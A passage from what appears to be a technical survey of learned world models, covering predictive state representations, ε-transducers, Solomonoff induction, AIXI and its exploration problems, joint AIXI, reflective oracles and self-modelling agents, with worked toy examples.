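Even with suitable data, the convergence guarantee doesn't ensure that a model learned from a limited number of runs will predict well. Downey, Hefny and Gordon (2017), in *Practical Learning of Predictive State Representations*, report that PSRs saw little practical use because they often predicted poorly. The regression fits one-step updates from the states in the training data. When the model runs on its own, small errors lead to states outside that data, where its updates are less accurate, and it can even produce negative probabilities. Downey and colleagues start from the spectral solution and then adjust the weights by gradient descent to reduce the errors the model makes while running. This improved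 predictions on real and artificial data from processes without actions. Gradient descent applied over several steps in this way is the same procedure that trains a recurrent neural network.

Neural networks now do much of this work. Zhu describes current models with learned internal states as approximate predictive representations. Some predict their own future internal states instead of future images. Unlike a PSR, such a model can make its predictions trivially correct by giving nearly every observation the same internal state, so its designers have to add a penalty that keeps the states spread out. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) applies the older idea to states written in ordinary text, and uses predictions many steps ahead both to train and to evaluate the state.

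### The smallest exact model

The size of a linear PSR is the number of linearly independent rows in the system-dynamics matrix. We can also count the distinct rows. Two histories with identical rows give the same prediction for every experiment, so an agent loses nothing by treating them as one state. Researchers in computational mechanics call each class of histories with the same row a causal state. The histories of the three-state box fall into five such classes, which are the five rows of the table above. The agent is still uncertain about the hidden state in the first two and knows it in the other three.

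The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the ε-transducer, which *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) introduced as an extension of a similar model for processes without inputs. In an ε-transducer, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. It is the unique smallest exact model with this property, so it gives a standard for comparison with whatever an agent has learned.

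Baltieri and colleagues use it to compare models of the environment channel, the agent channel, and the joint stream the two produce. Each model merges histories that lead it to the same predictions, so two histories may share a state in one model but not in another.

In their example from the first section, the agent can reset a hidden bit by a coin flip or hold it fixed. If each reading of the bit is correct 90% of the time, then after a reset and a reading of 1, the bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Each further hold that reads 1 multiplies the odds by nine, so the probability rises to 0.988, then 0.9986, without ever reaching 1. The chance that the next hold reads 1 also rises, from 0.82 to 0.890 to 0.899. No two of these histories give the same predictions, so the exact model of the environment has infinitely many states.

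Now suppose a simple controller chooses the actions. It resets, then holds once. If that hold reads 1, it holds once more before resetting, and otherwise it resets straight away. The joint model needs only five states:

| Readings since the last reset began | Next action | Chance that the bit is 1 | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ready for a new reset | reset | no longer matters | 0.5 |
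| 1 | hold | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0 | hold | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1, 1 | hold | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| 0, 1 | hold | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Baltieri and colleagues use these to construct a support-restricted model of the environment, which covers only the actions that the controller might take. It has the same five states and a sixth for actions the controller would not take. Given such an action, the model outputs a special "unsupported" symbol and stays in the sixth state from then on. They prove that such a model can always be built from the joint model, and that it has at most one more state than the joint model.

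### A small model of a large environment

An agent that learns from its own runs with this controller could arrive at the five-state model and predict those runs as well as possible. But it would fail to predict the result of holding at a point where the controller always resets. After readings of 1, 1 and 1, another hold would read 1 with probability 0.90, but after 0 and 0 the probability is 0.11. The model puts both histories in the same state, "ready for a new reset", so it has discarded the information that distinguishes them, and a better predictor that uses that state can't recover it. The ideal restricted model marks the question as unsupported, whereas an ordinary neural network would produce a number anyway.

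A learned model may therefore be small only because the controller behaves in only a few ways. If the controller always had some chance of taking either action, the restricted model would become the full one, which has infinitely many states. Baltieri and colleagues advise anyone inspecting the internal state of an AI system to ask first whether it is a state of the environment, of the agent, or of their interaction.

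An infinite number of states need not mean an infinitely complicated rule, though. The environment has two hidden states, so its rank is at most 2, and a linear PSR can follow it with one changing number. Let q be the chance that a hold would read 1. A reset sets q to 0.82 or 0.18, depending on the reading. After a hold, the new value is

1 − 0.09/q if the reading was 1

0.09/(1 − q) if the reading was 0

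With these two formulas, an agent can predict the hundredth hold as easily as the first.

The controller's own runs are enough to learn the first formula. They include runs from both q = 0.82 and q = 0.18 in which the controller holds again after a first hold reads 1. If the agent assumes rank 2, the probability of reading 1 twice must be a linear function of q, and these two points determine it as q − 0.09. Dividing by q gives the formula. The agent can then predict a long series of holds that it has never tried, as long as every reading is 1. But the controller always resets after a hold that reads 0, so its runs contain no evidence for the second formula. An assumption about rank lets an agent extend its data to longer experiments, but it can't make up for missing data about a step that the policy never takes.

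### Inferring properties that no experiment shows directly

PSRs and ε-transducers don't use hidden variables, but a learner may predict better if it forms something like them. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that studies 27 objects by experiment. The objects differ in mass, size and electric charge, each of which has three possible values. The agent sees only an object's number, from 1 to 27. It can choose among six experiments, two for each property, such as putting the object on a scale or hitting it to see how it moves. Each experiment has three possible outcomes, and the agent rewards itself when it predicts the outcome correctly.

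The agent's memory is a network with three layers: one node for each object, nine nodes with no assigned meaning, and one node for each of the 18 possible predictions. To make a prediction, the agent takes a random path from the object's node through one of the middle nodes, and a correct prediction strengthens the two links it used. A "boredom" rule makes the agent move on from experiments it can already predict for that object.

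After five million rounds, the three-layer agents were right at least 90% of the time. A simpler agent that linked objects directly to predictions reached that level in about 10,000 rounds. The extra layer helped when Ried and colleagues withheld all feedback on one combination of object and experiment. The three-layer agents predicted that result correctly 69% of the time on average, though with wide variation, while the simpler agents stayed at chance, one in three. The researchers also examined the links in 20 of the three-layer agents and found that the middle nodes fell into groups corresponding to an average of 3.00 hidden variables, each of which predicted about two experiments.

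The middle nodes make this possible because experiments on the same property share them. If hitting an object has linked it to the node for "heavy", that node also leads to the right prediction for the scale. The researchers gave the agent some help by providing exactly nine middle nodes, one for each value of each property. Early tests suggested that extra nodes slow learning only a little, while too few seriously hinder it. The objects also never change, so the agent has no state to update after each action.

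## Weighing every program: Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The learners in the last two sections can trust their models only if the environment is guaranteed in advance to be limited in some way, such as having at most n states or a finite rank. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that needs no such limit. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives shorter programs more weight, and drops those that disagree with the observations. It assumes only that some program could simulate the true environment, and Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this holds for every physical system we know of.

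In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction to an agent that acts, which he named AIXI. Nobody can run either one, because the calculation never ends. They are still worth studying, because a lack of computing power can't explain anything AIXI fails to learn about its environment.

### Programs as hypotheses

Take a universal computer U, one that can run any program, and suppose that someone writes its program in binary by flipping a coin for each bit. Any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The probability that the computer's output begins with the record x is

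M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

To avoid counting the same program repeatedly, the sum excludes programs with extra final bits that U does not need to produce x. Given x, the next symbol is a with probability M(xa) / M(x).

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, although the coin is not biased toward simplicity. About a thousand times as many 1,000-bit strings begin with a given 10-bit program as with a given 20-bit program.

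Solomonoff's predictor has a second form, which agrees with the first up to a constant factor. It averages over environments ν that give probabilities instead of definite outputs:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Here K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of the shortest program that computes ν. The weights w(ν) form the universal prior. A prior gives the weight of each hypothesis before the agent has seen any data.

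To model an environment that responds to actions, the program takes the actions as input:

ξ(o₁ … oₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p that output o₁ … oₜ when given a₁ … aₜ

The program must output each observation before it reads the next action, so later presses can't affect earlier readings. The double bar means the actions are inputs, which the program doesn't have to predict. (*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a variant called joint AIXI, in which a single distribution covers both actions and observations.) This sum is AIXI's entire model of its environment, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it AIXI's "world model".

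AIXI uses the model to choose actions. Each observation oₖ now includes a reward rₖ between 0 and 1, and the discount factors γₖ set how much the agent cares about rewards at different times. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, gives the full rule. For a fixed final step m, it amounts to choosing the action aₜ that maximises

Σ(oₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(oₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ) [γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ] × ξ(o₁ … oₘ ‖ a₁ … aₘ)

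In words, the agent considers every possible future, weights each one's total reward by its probability, and assumes that the agent will also make the best choice at every later step.

### Four programs and eight presses

The three-state box shows how the weights change. In this example, only four programs exist, and their lengths are invented. "Dark" always keeps the lamp dark (4 bits). "Coin" lights it at random half the time (6 bits). "Box" is the true three-state machine (10 bits). "Rival" is the first section's machine whose button A stops working after the first press of B (15 bits). As before, the agent presses A four times, then B four times. After each reading, it updates the programs' weights by Bayes' rule.

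| Program | Start | After A: dark | After A: lit | After four presses | After eight presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 79.0% | 87.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 19.7% | 11.0% | 79.5% | 49.2% | 5.7% |
| Box | 1.2% | 1.4% | 19.9% | 49.2% | 91.4% |
| Rival | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.9% |

The agent can now predict the results of presses it hasn't made. The box is back in state 0. If the agent presses B, the lamp will light with probability 34/35, or 97%. If it presses A twice instead, the second press will light the lamp with probability 33/35, or 94%.

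The record supports these two answers to different degrees. If the agent keeps pressing only B, Coin's weight approaches zero and the first answer approaches 100%. The second approaches 32/33, or about 97%, because Box and Rival make the same predictions for every press the agent makes, so by Murjani and Patel's theorem their odds stay at 32 to 1. Those odds come entirely from a five-bit difference in program length, not from the record.

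### Why the total error is finite

Solomonoff proved that his predictor's errors have a finite expected total, however long it runs. With actions, the theorem is as follows. Let μ be the true environment, and at each step add up the squared differences between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to each possible observation. The expected total over all steps is at most

ln(1 / w(μ)) = K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.69 K(μ)

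An infinite series of errors can have a finite total only if the errors shrink to zero. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives a short proof of the version with actions. The mixture ξ includes μ with weight w(μ), so for any record x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x)

The logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) is therefore at most K(μ) bits. It is also the sum of one term for each observation, and the expected value of each term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. So the expected divergences add up to at most K(μ) bits. At each step the squared error is at most ln 2 times the divergence, which gives the bound. The policy's probabilities don't affect the bound, because they appear in both μ's and ξ's probability for a history and cancel.

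In the toy example, the squared errors over the eight presses add up to about 2.5. The second press accounts for 1.7 of that, because the lamp lit when Dark still had most of the weight. The theorem's upper bound on this sum is 4.4, based on Box's starting share of 1.2%.

The proof does not require the environment to have finitely many states, to return to earlier ones, or to allow a reset. But it doesn't show when the errors will occur. Rathmanner and Hutter describe an environment that repeatedly shows the same complicated picture. If describing the picture takes a million bits, the theorem allows on the order of a million errors, yet one viewing is enough to learn nearly everything. They cite a refined bound on future errors, which replaces K(μ) with the complexity of μ given the record so far. If an environment behaves simply for years and then changes, the predictor would still make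 most of its errors after the change.

### A prior that stops an agent from exploring

The expected total covers only the histories that the agent's own policy produces, so it doesn't limit errors about other actions. Suwandi gives a minimal case with one safe action and one untried action. The model correctly predicts that the safe action earns a reward half the time, but it gives the untried action a 10% chance of earning one when the true chance is 90%. If the agent always takes the safe action, its predicted probabilities are always correct, but its expected reward is 0.4 lower each time than it would be with the untried action.

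Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that whether AIXI explores enough to correct such mistakes depends on its prior. Some priors prevent it from exploring at all, even though its plans account for the value of what it might learn.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when the lamp on the three-state box is lit and 0 otherwise. Always pressing A lights the lamp on every third press. Alternating the buttons between states 0 and 2 would light it on every second press. Leike and Hutter's construction starts with any computable policy π, such as "always press A", any universal mixture ξ, and a small number ε. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They call this outcome "hell". The new mixture is

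ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

This is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment has some weight, and the convergence theorem holds for it too. But ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows π, so the odds between them remain 1 to ε.

With ε = 0.1, the agent gives hell a probability of 10/11 for as long as it keeps pressing A. Let the value of a policy be its discounted average reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Pressing B has a value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if it earns the maximum reward under ξ, while pressing A has a value of about 1/3 for a patient agent. So the agent never presses B and never gets evidence against its wrong belief about B. It would press B only if it came to expect a value below about 0.1 from pressing A.

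The same construction works for any computable policy that keeps earning some reward. In a bit-prediction game, it can make AIXI predict only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than guessing. Another of Leike and Hutter's priors scrambles the effects of actions so that an agent with a fixed lifetime is indifferent between all its actions.

These results apply to Bayesian agents generally, though Leike and Hutter note an exception. An agent will eventually act optimally, whatever its prior, if it looks further ahead as time passes and every candidate environment is fully observed and lets it return to any state.

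### The choice of computer

A prior like this amounts to choosing an odd universal computer on which the program for hell is very short. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because a program for one computer will run on another with an added interpreter of fixed length. Changing computers therefore changes K(μ), and the bound on total error, by at most a constant. No such theorem is known for AIXI, and the dogmatic prior rules out a general one, because AIXI's prior also determines which data it collects.

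Rathmanner and Hutter suggest using only "natural" computers, meaning those with a short interpreter on some agreed reference computer. This rule may not exclude enough computers. Leike and Hutter calculate that simulating the ordinary computer on the dogmatic one takes only four extra bits when ε is 0.1. Simulating the dogmatic computer on the ordinary one takes a constant number of extra bits plus the lengths of the descriptions of π and ε, and a policy such as "always press A" has a very short description. Somebody would also have to choose the reference computer. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a natural choice from how easily computers can simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) treats the question as open.

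### Agents that explore on purpose

Another remedy is to change what the agent wants. Laurent Orseau and colleagues designed knowledge-seeking agents, which ignore reward and act only to learn. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), an early version that seeks high-entropy observations gets distracted by noise. A lamp that lights at random could hold its attention indefinitely. A later version instead maximises its expected information gain, which measures how much the new observations h′ will shift its weights on the candidate environments:

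IG(h′ | h) = Σ w(ν | hh′) log [ w(ν | hh′) / w(ν | h) ]

In the toy example, after many presses of B, another press of B has an expected gain of zero. Pressing A twice has an expected gain of about 0.2 bits, because it will eliminate either Box or Rival. The agent therefore presses A twice, an experiment missing from its record. Unlike AIXI's model, it is also guaranteed to learn to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

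Most agents also need to earn reward. In 2013 Tor Lattimore proposed BayesExp, which alternates between seeking reward and maximising information gain. The gap between its value and the best possible value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero, and it too learns about untried actions. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

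An agent using Thompson sampling explores while seeking reward. It picks one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. On the box, this would soon rule out Rival. If Rival were true, A would have stopped working, so the agent could light the lamp with B and then keep it lit by pressing A. Once the agent picks Rival, it will try this, see the lamp go dark, and drop Rival permanently.

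Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero. If the environment also allows recovery from mistakes, and the discounting meets some mild conditions, the total reward the agent loses grows more slowly than time. Mistakes become rarer but may never stop. For example, if a locked path to a reward might open at any time, the agent keeps going back to check. It may also never learn about actions that aren't part of the best policy for any candidate environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends Thompson sampling to fix the problem of bad priors in AIXI. Thompson sampling does fix the problem for reward, but it doesn't guarantee a correct model of what every possible action would do.

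An agent can also be optimistic and assume that it is in the most favourable environment still consistent with the record. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that such agents perform well with high probability if the list of candidate environments is finite.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, an "inquisitive" agent with the strongest guarantee for all computable environments. Inq usually maximises reward, but at each step it may take an action from an "expedition", a plan of a given length that maximises expected information gain. The probability of this is proportional to the expected gain, up to a limit that is lower for longer expeditions.

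Inq's value approaches the best possible value with probability 1, provided that the agent does not become ever more far-sighted. The proof relies on a prior with finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain. The information it expects to gain from expeditions of any fixed length must eventually fall to zero, and the agent explores less as this expected gain shrinks. Inq's predictions therefore converge for every plan of that length, including plans it has never tried.

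With the dogmatic prior, Inq would eventually press B, because finding out whether hell is real provides up to 0.44 bits of information. If hell is real, the agent is then stuck there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that destroys itself on its first step also counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from then on. Leike and colleagues similarly point out that an agent with this kind of guarantee has to explore every trap in case it contains treasure. AIXI with a dogmatic prior avoids such traps only because it avoids everything it hasn't tried.

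Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified version of Inq in grid worlds where one cell dispensed a reward 75% of the time. On a 10 × 10 grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 × 20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. The planners could look only six steps ahead. Cohen and colleagues think the Thompson agent often picked an environment whose dispenser was out of range and then moved at random.

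### Approximations that run

To calculate M(x) exactly, one would have to know which programs will ever produce x, and no procedure can determine this for programs that are still running. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that rise towards M(x), but one never knows how close they are. No computable policy can match Inq's guarantee across all computable environments. *Solomonoff induction* argues that every computable approximation also loses the method's distinctive strength, its reliability in every computable environment. It also shows that any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of universal computer and limits, so calling a predictor an approximation guarantees very little about it.

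Early approximations considered only a restricted set of programs. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI, which Suwandi describes as a context-tree mixture combined with Monte Carlo planning. A context tree predicts the next symbol from a limited number of recent ones, and the mixture gives more weight to trees with shorter binary codes. Rathmanner and Hutter call this mixture a very efficient practical approximation of M. The planner samples possible futures instead of listing them all. Such a model has trouble with environments like the float-and-reset problem in the last section, where the most recent steps may lack the information the agent needs.

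More recent work trains a neural network to do the weighing. In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues generated training sequences by running programs on universal Turing machines, with limits on program length and running time. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) explains why this should work. Suppose each training sequence comes from an environment picked with probability w(ν), and the network learns to minimise its log loss, a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to what came next. The best possible network is then the mixture ξ. The network does not have to list the programs, because training builds the weighing into its fixed connections.

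Real networks fall short of this ideal. Li and Teng ask what happens if a network's total log loss exceeds the minimum by η bits. Averaged over environments by weight, the extra squared error is only of order η. In a single environment μ, though, the total error can be of order

K(μ) + η 2^(K(μ))

and they prove that infinitely many computable environments can do this badly. Suppose an environment opens with observations to which ξ gives probability 1/1024. Take a network that matches ξ everywhere except that, after this opening, it gives even odds for the next 102 observations. The opening is so rare in training that the mistake costs at most 0.1 bits on average. In that environment, however, the opening always occurs. If what follows is fully determined, each of the 102 predictions has a squared error of 1/2, for a total of 51. The ideal predictor's total is no more than about 7 if the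 environment's weight is also about 1/1024.

Suwandi extends this result to agents that act, where an action can also be rare in training. If the training policy takes the relevant action in one run out of 100, the same 0.1 bits can hide 10,240 bad predictions, with a total squared error of 5,120. The two kinds of rarity multiply only when the observations have identified the environment before these predictions. If all the candidates look alike up to that point, only the rarity of the action matters.

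A planner can then seek out the worst of these errors. In another of Suwandi's examples, an agent chooses between two options 20 times and then may receive a reward. Every sequence of choices has a 50% chance of reward except the one that repeats the first option 20 times, which has 25%, but the model predicts 75% for that sequence. Training with random actions tries it about once in a million runs, so the model's expected excess loss is less than a millionth of a bit. But a planner that compares all the sequences will choose this one, because the model gives it the highest chance of reward.

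Suwandi also proves a limit on such losses. Suppose a new policy reaches most situations at most c times as often as the training policy did. The model's estimate of the policy's value is then wrong by at most

δ + √(0.35 c η)

where δ is the probability that the new policy enters a situation outside that limit. Training on a wider range of environments does not reduce δ if the same policy collects all the data. The training runs have to include other ways of acting, and they help whether or not those ways earn much reward.

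## Agents that predict their own actions as well

AIXI predicts its observations but not its own actions, which it treats as given inputs. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. The computer that makes a robot's decisions is part of the world the robot acts on, so a robot has no such outside position. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, points out that traditional models of rational action assume a clean separation between agent and environment, so their agents never have to reason about themselves.

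The most direct fix is for the agent to predict its own actions too. It then models one sequence, a₁o₁a₂o₂…, as the output of a single process that includes the agent. Baltieri and colleagues' joint model describes the same sequence. To choose an action, the agent works out how the sequence would probably continue after each action it could take.

### Actions as evidence

A joint hypothesis λ gives a probability for every action as well as every observation, so it contains both a policy and an environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls it a "universe". The agent's model is a weighted average of universes:

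ρ(x) = Σ w(λ) λ(x)

Bayes' rule now changes the weights twice in each step, once after the action and once after the observation. If the agent is considering action a after history h, its prediction is

ρ(o | h a) = ρ(h a o) / ρ(h a)

Dividing by ρ(h a) gives more weight to universes in which the agent was likely to take action a. The agent therefore treats its action as evidence about the environment before the action has had any effect.

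For example, suppose an agent with two buttons considers only two universes, with equal weight. In both, button A lights a lamp half the time. In "Bright", B always lights the lamp, and the agent presses B 1% of the time. In "Dim", B never lights it, and the agent presses B 10% of the time. At the start, the probability of pressing B is 5.5%, and the probability of pressing B and seeing the lamp light is 0.5%. The agent's prediction for B is therefore 0.5/5.5, or 9%. If it then presses only A, its predictions change as follows:

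| | Start | After 10 presses of A | After 50 presses of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Bright | 50% | 72% | 99% |
| Chance that the agent presses B next | 5.5% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Chance that B would light the lamp | 9% | 21% | 92% |
| The same, if actions don't count as evidence | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The agent has not seen what B does. Both universes gave the same probability to every lamp reading, so a learner that updated only on observations would keep its odds even, as Murjani and Patel's theorem requires. The joint model's odds change because each press of A has probability 0.99 in Bright and 0.90 in Dim.

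If the agent's designer knew the wiring, the agent's habits might be evidence about what B does. If the wiring has nothing to do with the agent, the rise from 9% to 92% is an error, like the delusions in the first section. The prior determines which view the agent takes. If the prior treats policies and environments as independent, so that each universe's weight is its policy's weight times its environment's weight, the agent gets the result in the bottom row.

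The two rows correspond to two philosophical theories of choice. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what taking it would indicate about the world, while causal decision theory judges it only by what it would cause. Predicting actions and observations jointly leads naturally to the evidential theory.

### What joint AIXI can and can't learn

Joint AIXI applies this idea to every program. It uses the universal distribution M from the last section, but on a record of alternating actions and observations, so its programs print both. The programs in AIXI's mixture ξ print only the observations. Joint AIXI predicts the next observation with M(h a o) / M(h a) and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward.

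Researchers generally assumed that such an agent would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no solid formal proof. Researchers suspected failure because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any hypothesis in its mixture. The process that generates its actions is therefore outside the mixture, so the usual convergence theorem doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and ask whether the predictor still learns the environment.

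In about the simplest environment possible, each observation repeats the action before it. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that there is a sequence in which every second bit copies the previous one, yet M's probability for the copied bit does not converge to 1. If the first bit of each pair is an action and the second an observation, joint AIXI's model fails to learn the copying rule on that sequence.

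Joint AIXI's predictions fall short by some fixed amount infinitely often, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of observations shrinks to zero. AIXI's mixture always gives that sequence at least the starting weight of the copying program, which doesn't have to predict the actions. In the joint mixture, a hypothesis that copies must also predict the actions, and it loses weight relative to any rival that predicts them better. Joint AIXI's model therefore can't match AIXI's on every record, even up to a constant factor. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's model can't match joint AIXI's either.

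A small correction to M, called normalisation, removes the failure in this case. M's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing or run forever. Normalisation rescales them to add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues proved that if a computable rule fixes certain bits from the ones before them, the normalised predictor learns those bits, however the other bits are chosen. Every deterministic environment in AIXI's class follows such a rule, because its next observation can be computed from the history in finite time. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the normalised model learns to predict any such environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

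Together, the two theorems show that joint AIXI's model fails on the adversary's sequence because it keeps assigning a non-negligible probability to the whole sequence ending. Normalisation changes only the total probability of the next bit, so even the original M must come to give the wrong bit almost no probability. The missing probability belongs to the possibility that no further bit will appear.

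Joint AIXI lies outside its own set of hypotheses, and it can fail to learn a trivial environment. But the action sequence that makes it fail is uncomputable and specially chosen, and joint AIXI's own policy might never produce one like it. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI fails when it chooses its own actions.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that avoids the problem. It extracts an environment from each joint hypothesis before averaging, and updates the weights only on observations. Up to a constant factor, it gives every record at least as much probability as either AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's does. In the two-button example, it would give the bottom row of the table.

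### Predicting what follows an action that won't happen

In the table, the agent's chance of pressing B falls to 1.1%. If that chance had been zero in both universes, the prediction of what follows B would have been zero divided by zero. An agent that knows exactly what it will do has no defined prediction of what would follow any other action, but it needs those predictions to compare its options and choose.

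*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the model gives every possible history a nonzero probability. The model can do this by including one universe in which all actions and observations are random. The prediction is then defined, but it may not be informative. If every other universe rules out B, the prediction comes entirely from the random one, and the agent will think that B lights the lamp half the time, whatever B really does.

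The requirement also fails in the limit where an agent becomes certain of its own policy. The remaining option is to take a sequence of models that are slightly uncertain about the policy and find the limit of their predictions as the uncertainty vanishes, but this limit depends on which sequence is chosen.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the action that looks best to an agent that predicts its own actions can depend on how it assigns a very small probability. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose an agent gives probability 1 − ε to both players cooperating and ε to both defecting. However small ε is, the agent predicts that if it defects, the other player will too. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1. If it instead assigns ε to the case where it alone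 defects, it predicts that the other player will cooperate anyway, and defecting is worth 3. As ε goes to zero, both models make the same prediction about what will happen, so the agent cannot use a record of mutual cooperation to choose between them.

### Including the agent among its own hypotheses

Joint predictions converge only if the mixture gives the true universe some weight, a condition game theorists call a "grain of truth". This condition is harder to meet here than for an ordinary environment, because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on the mixture. Adding the agent's current policy to the hypotheses changes the mixture, which can change the agent's choices so that it no longer follows the added policy.

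In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this circularity, called a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than p?", even about programs that use the oracle themselves. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering yes or no with equal probability, so the program prints 1 exactly half the time and neither answer counts as wrong.

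If the hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle, they can include the agent that weighs them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this method to joint prediction and adds a second oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the mixture's predictions. With either oracle, the agent's forecasts of its actions and observations converge to the true probabilities on the history it experiences.

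Each oracle has a drawback. When programs never answer, the reflective oracle has to divide their probability arbitrarily between the answers 0 and 1. The inductor leaves that probability out, as Solomonoff's predictor does, but it limits how many questions a program may ask, so agents that use it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. These agents must also all start from the same prior.

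### Planning with a self-model

An agent that can plan without limit does not need to predict its own behaviour, because it works out the best action at every later step. Such predictions help an agent with a short planning horizon. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the possible next actions and assumes that afterwards it will behave as its self-model predicts. Once the self-model has learned to predict the actions chosen by one-step planning, planning one step ahead with it has the effect of planning two steps ahead. As the self-model learns to predict these new actions, the effect grows to three steps, and so on. Self-AIXI keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies the method to joint beliefs about both and to planners that look k steps ahead.

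For this to work, the self-model has to be reasonably good even after actions the agent doesn't take. Let G(h, a) be the value the agent expects to lose after taking action a if it carries on as its self-model predicts, instead of in the best way its environment model allows. The agent is "sensibly off-policy" if, from some point on,

E[ maxₐ G(h, a) ] ≤ (1 + α) E[ G(h, aₜ) ], with α < 1/γ − 1

Here aₜ is the action the agent takes, and γ is the discount factor for one step. If γ is 0.9, the expected loss after the worst action is at most about 11% larger than after the chosen one.

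With an accurate self-model, the loss from planning only one step is at most γ times the largest G, and so at most γ(1 + α) times the loss one step later. The limit on α keeps this factor below 1, so repeating the argument over more steps brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, for example, the factor is 0.945, which compounds to about 0.06 over 50 steps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves convergence under this limit on α and some further assumptions about the mixture.

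*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture by Catt and colleagues that all reasonable sets of hypotheses satisfy the condition. For any fixed k, there is a computable environment and a choice of universal computer for which an agent with a Solomonoff prior never reaches the policy that is best according to its own model, even though the true universe is among its hypotheses.

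The proof uses an environment with two actions, "up" and "down". The agent's model of the environment is almost exactly right, even for actions it never takes. The error is in its self-model, which predicts with near certainty that the agent will go up, even just after it has gone down k times in a row. Suppose a large reward requires more than k downs in a row. A planner that looks k steps ahead can consider k downs, but it predicts that it will then go back up and miss the reward. It therefore goes up now, which confirms the self-model.

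An agent that plans further ahead as time passes avoids this problem without needing the condition. For agents with a fixed planning horizon, nobody has yet proved that any particular set of hypotheses meets the condition.

### Copies that learn to cooperate

Joint prediction matters most when the environment contains similar agents, because an agent's own choice is evidence about theirs. In one example from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to the other being a copy of itself, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior.

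Cooperating gains the agent 1 point if the other player is a copy, because both get 2 instead of 1, but loses it 1 point if the other player is independent, whatever that player does. So the agent should cooperate once it thinks the probability of a copy is above 50%. Suppose α is 10%, and in each of the early rounds half of the remaining policies in the prior would defect. Both agents defect at first. A copy would be certain to make the same move, while an independent player would have only an even chance of doing so, so the probability of a copy rises with each match, from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%. Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on.

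If policies that always defect had 20% of the prior, the probability of a copy could never rise above 36%, and the agents would defect forever. They would predict each other perfectly in either case, so they could never learn from their data which outcome was better.

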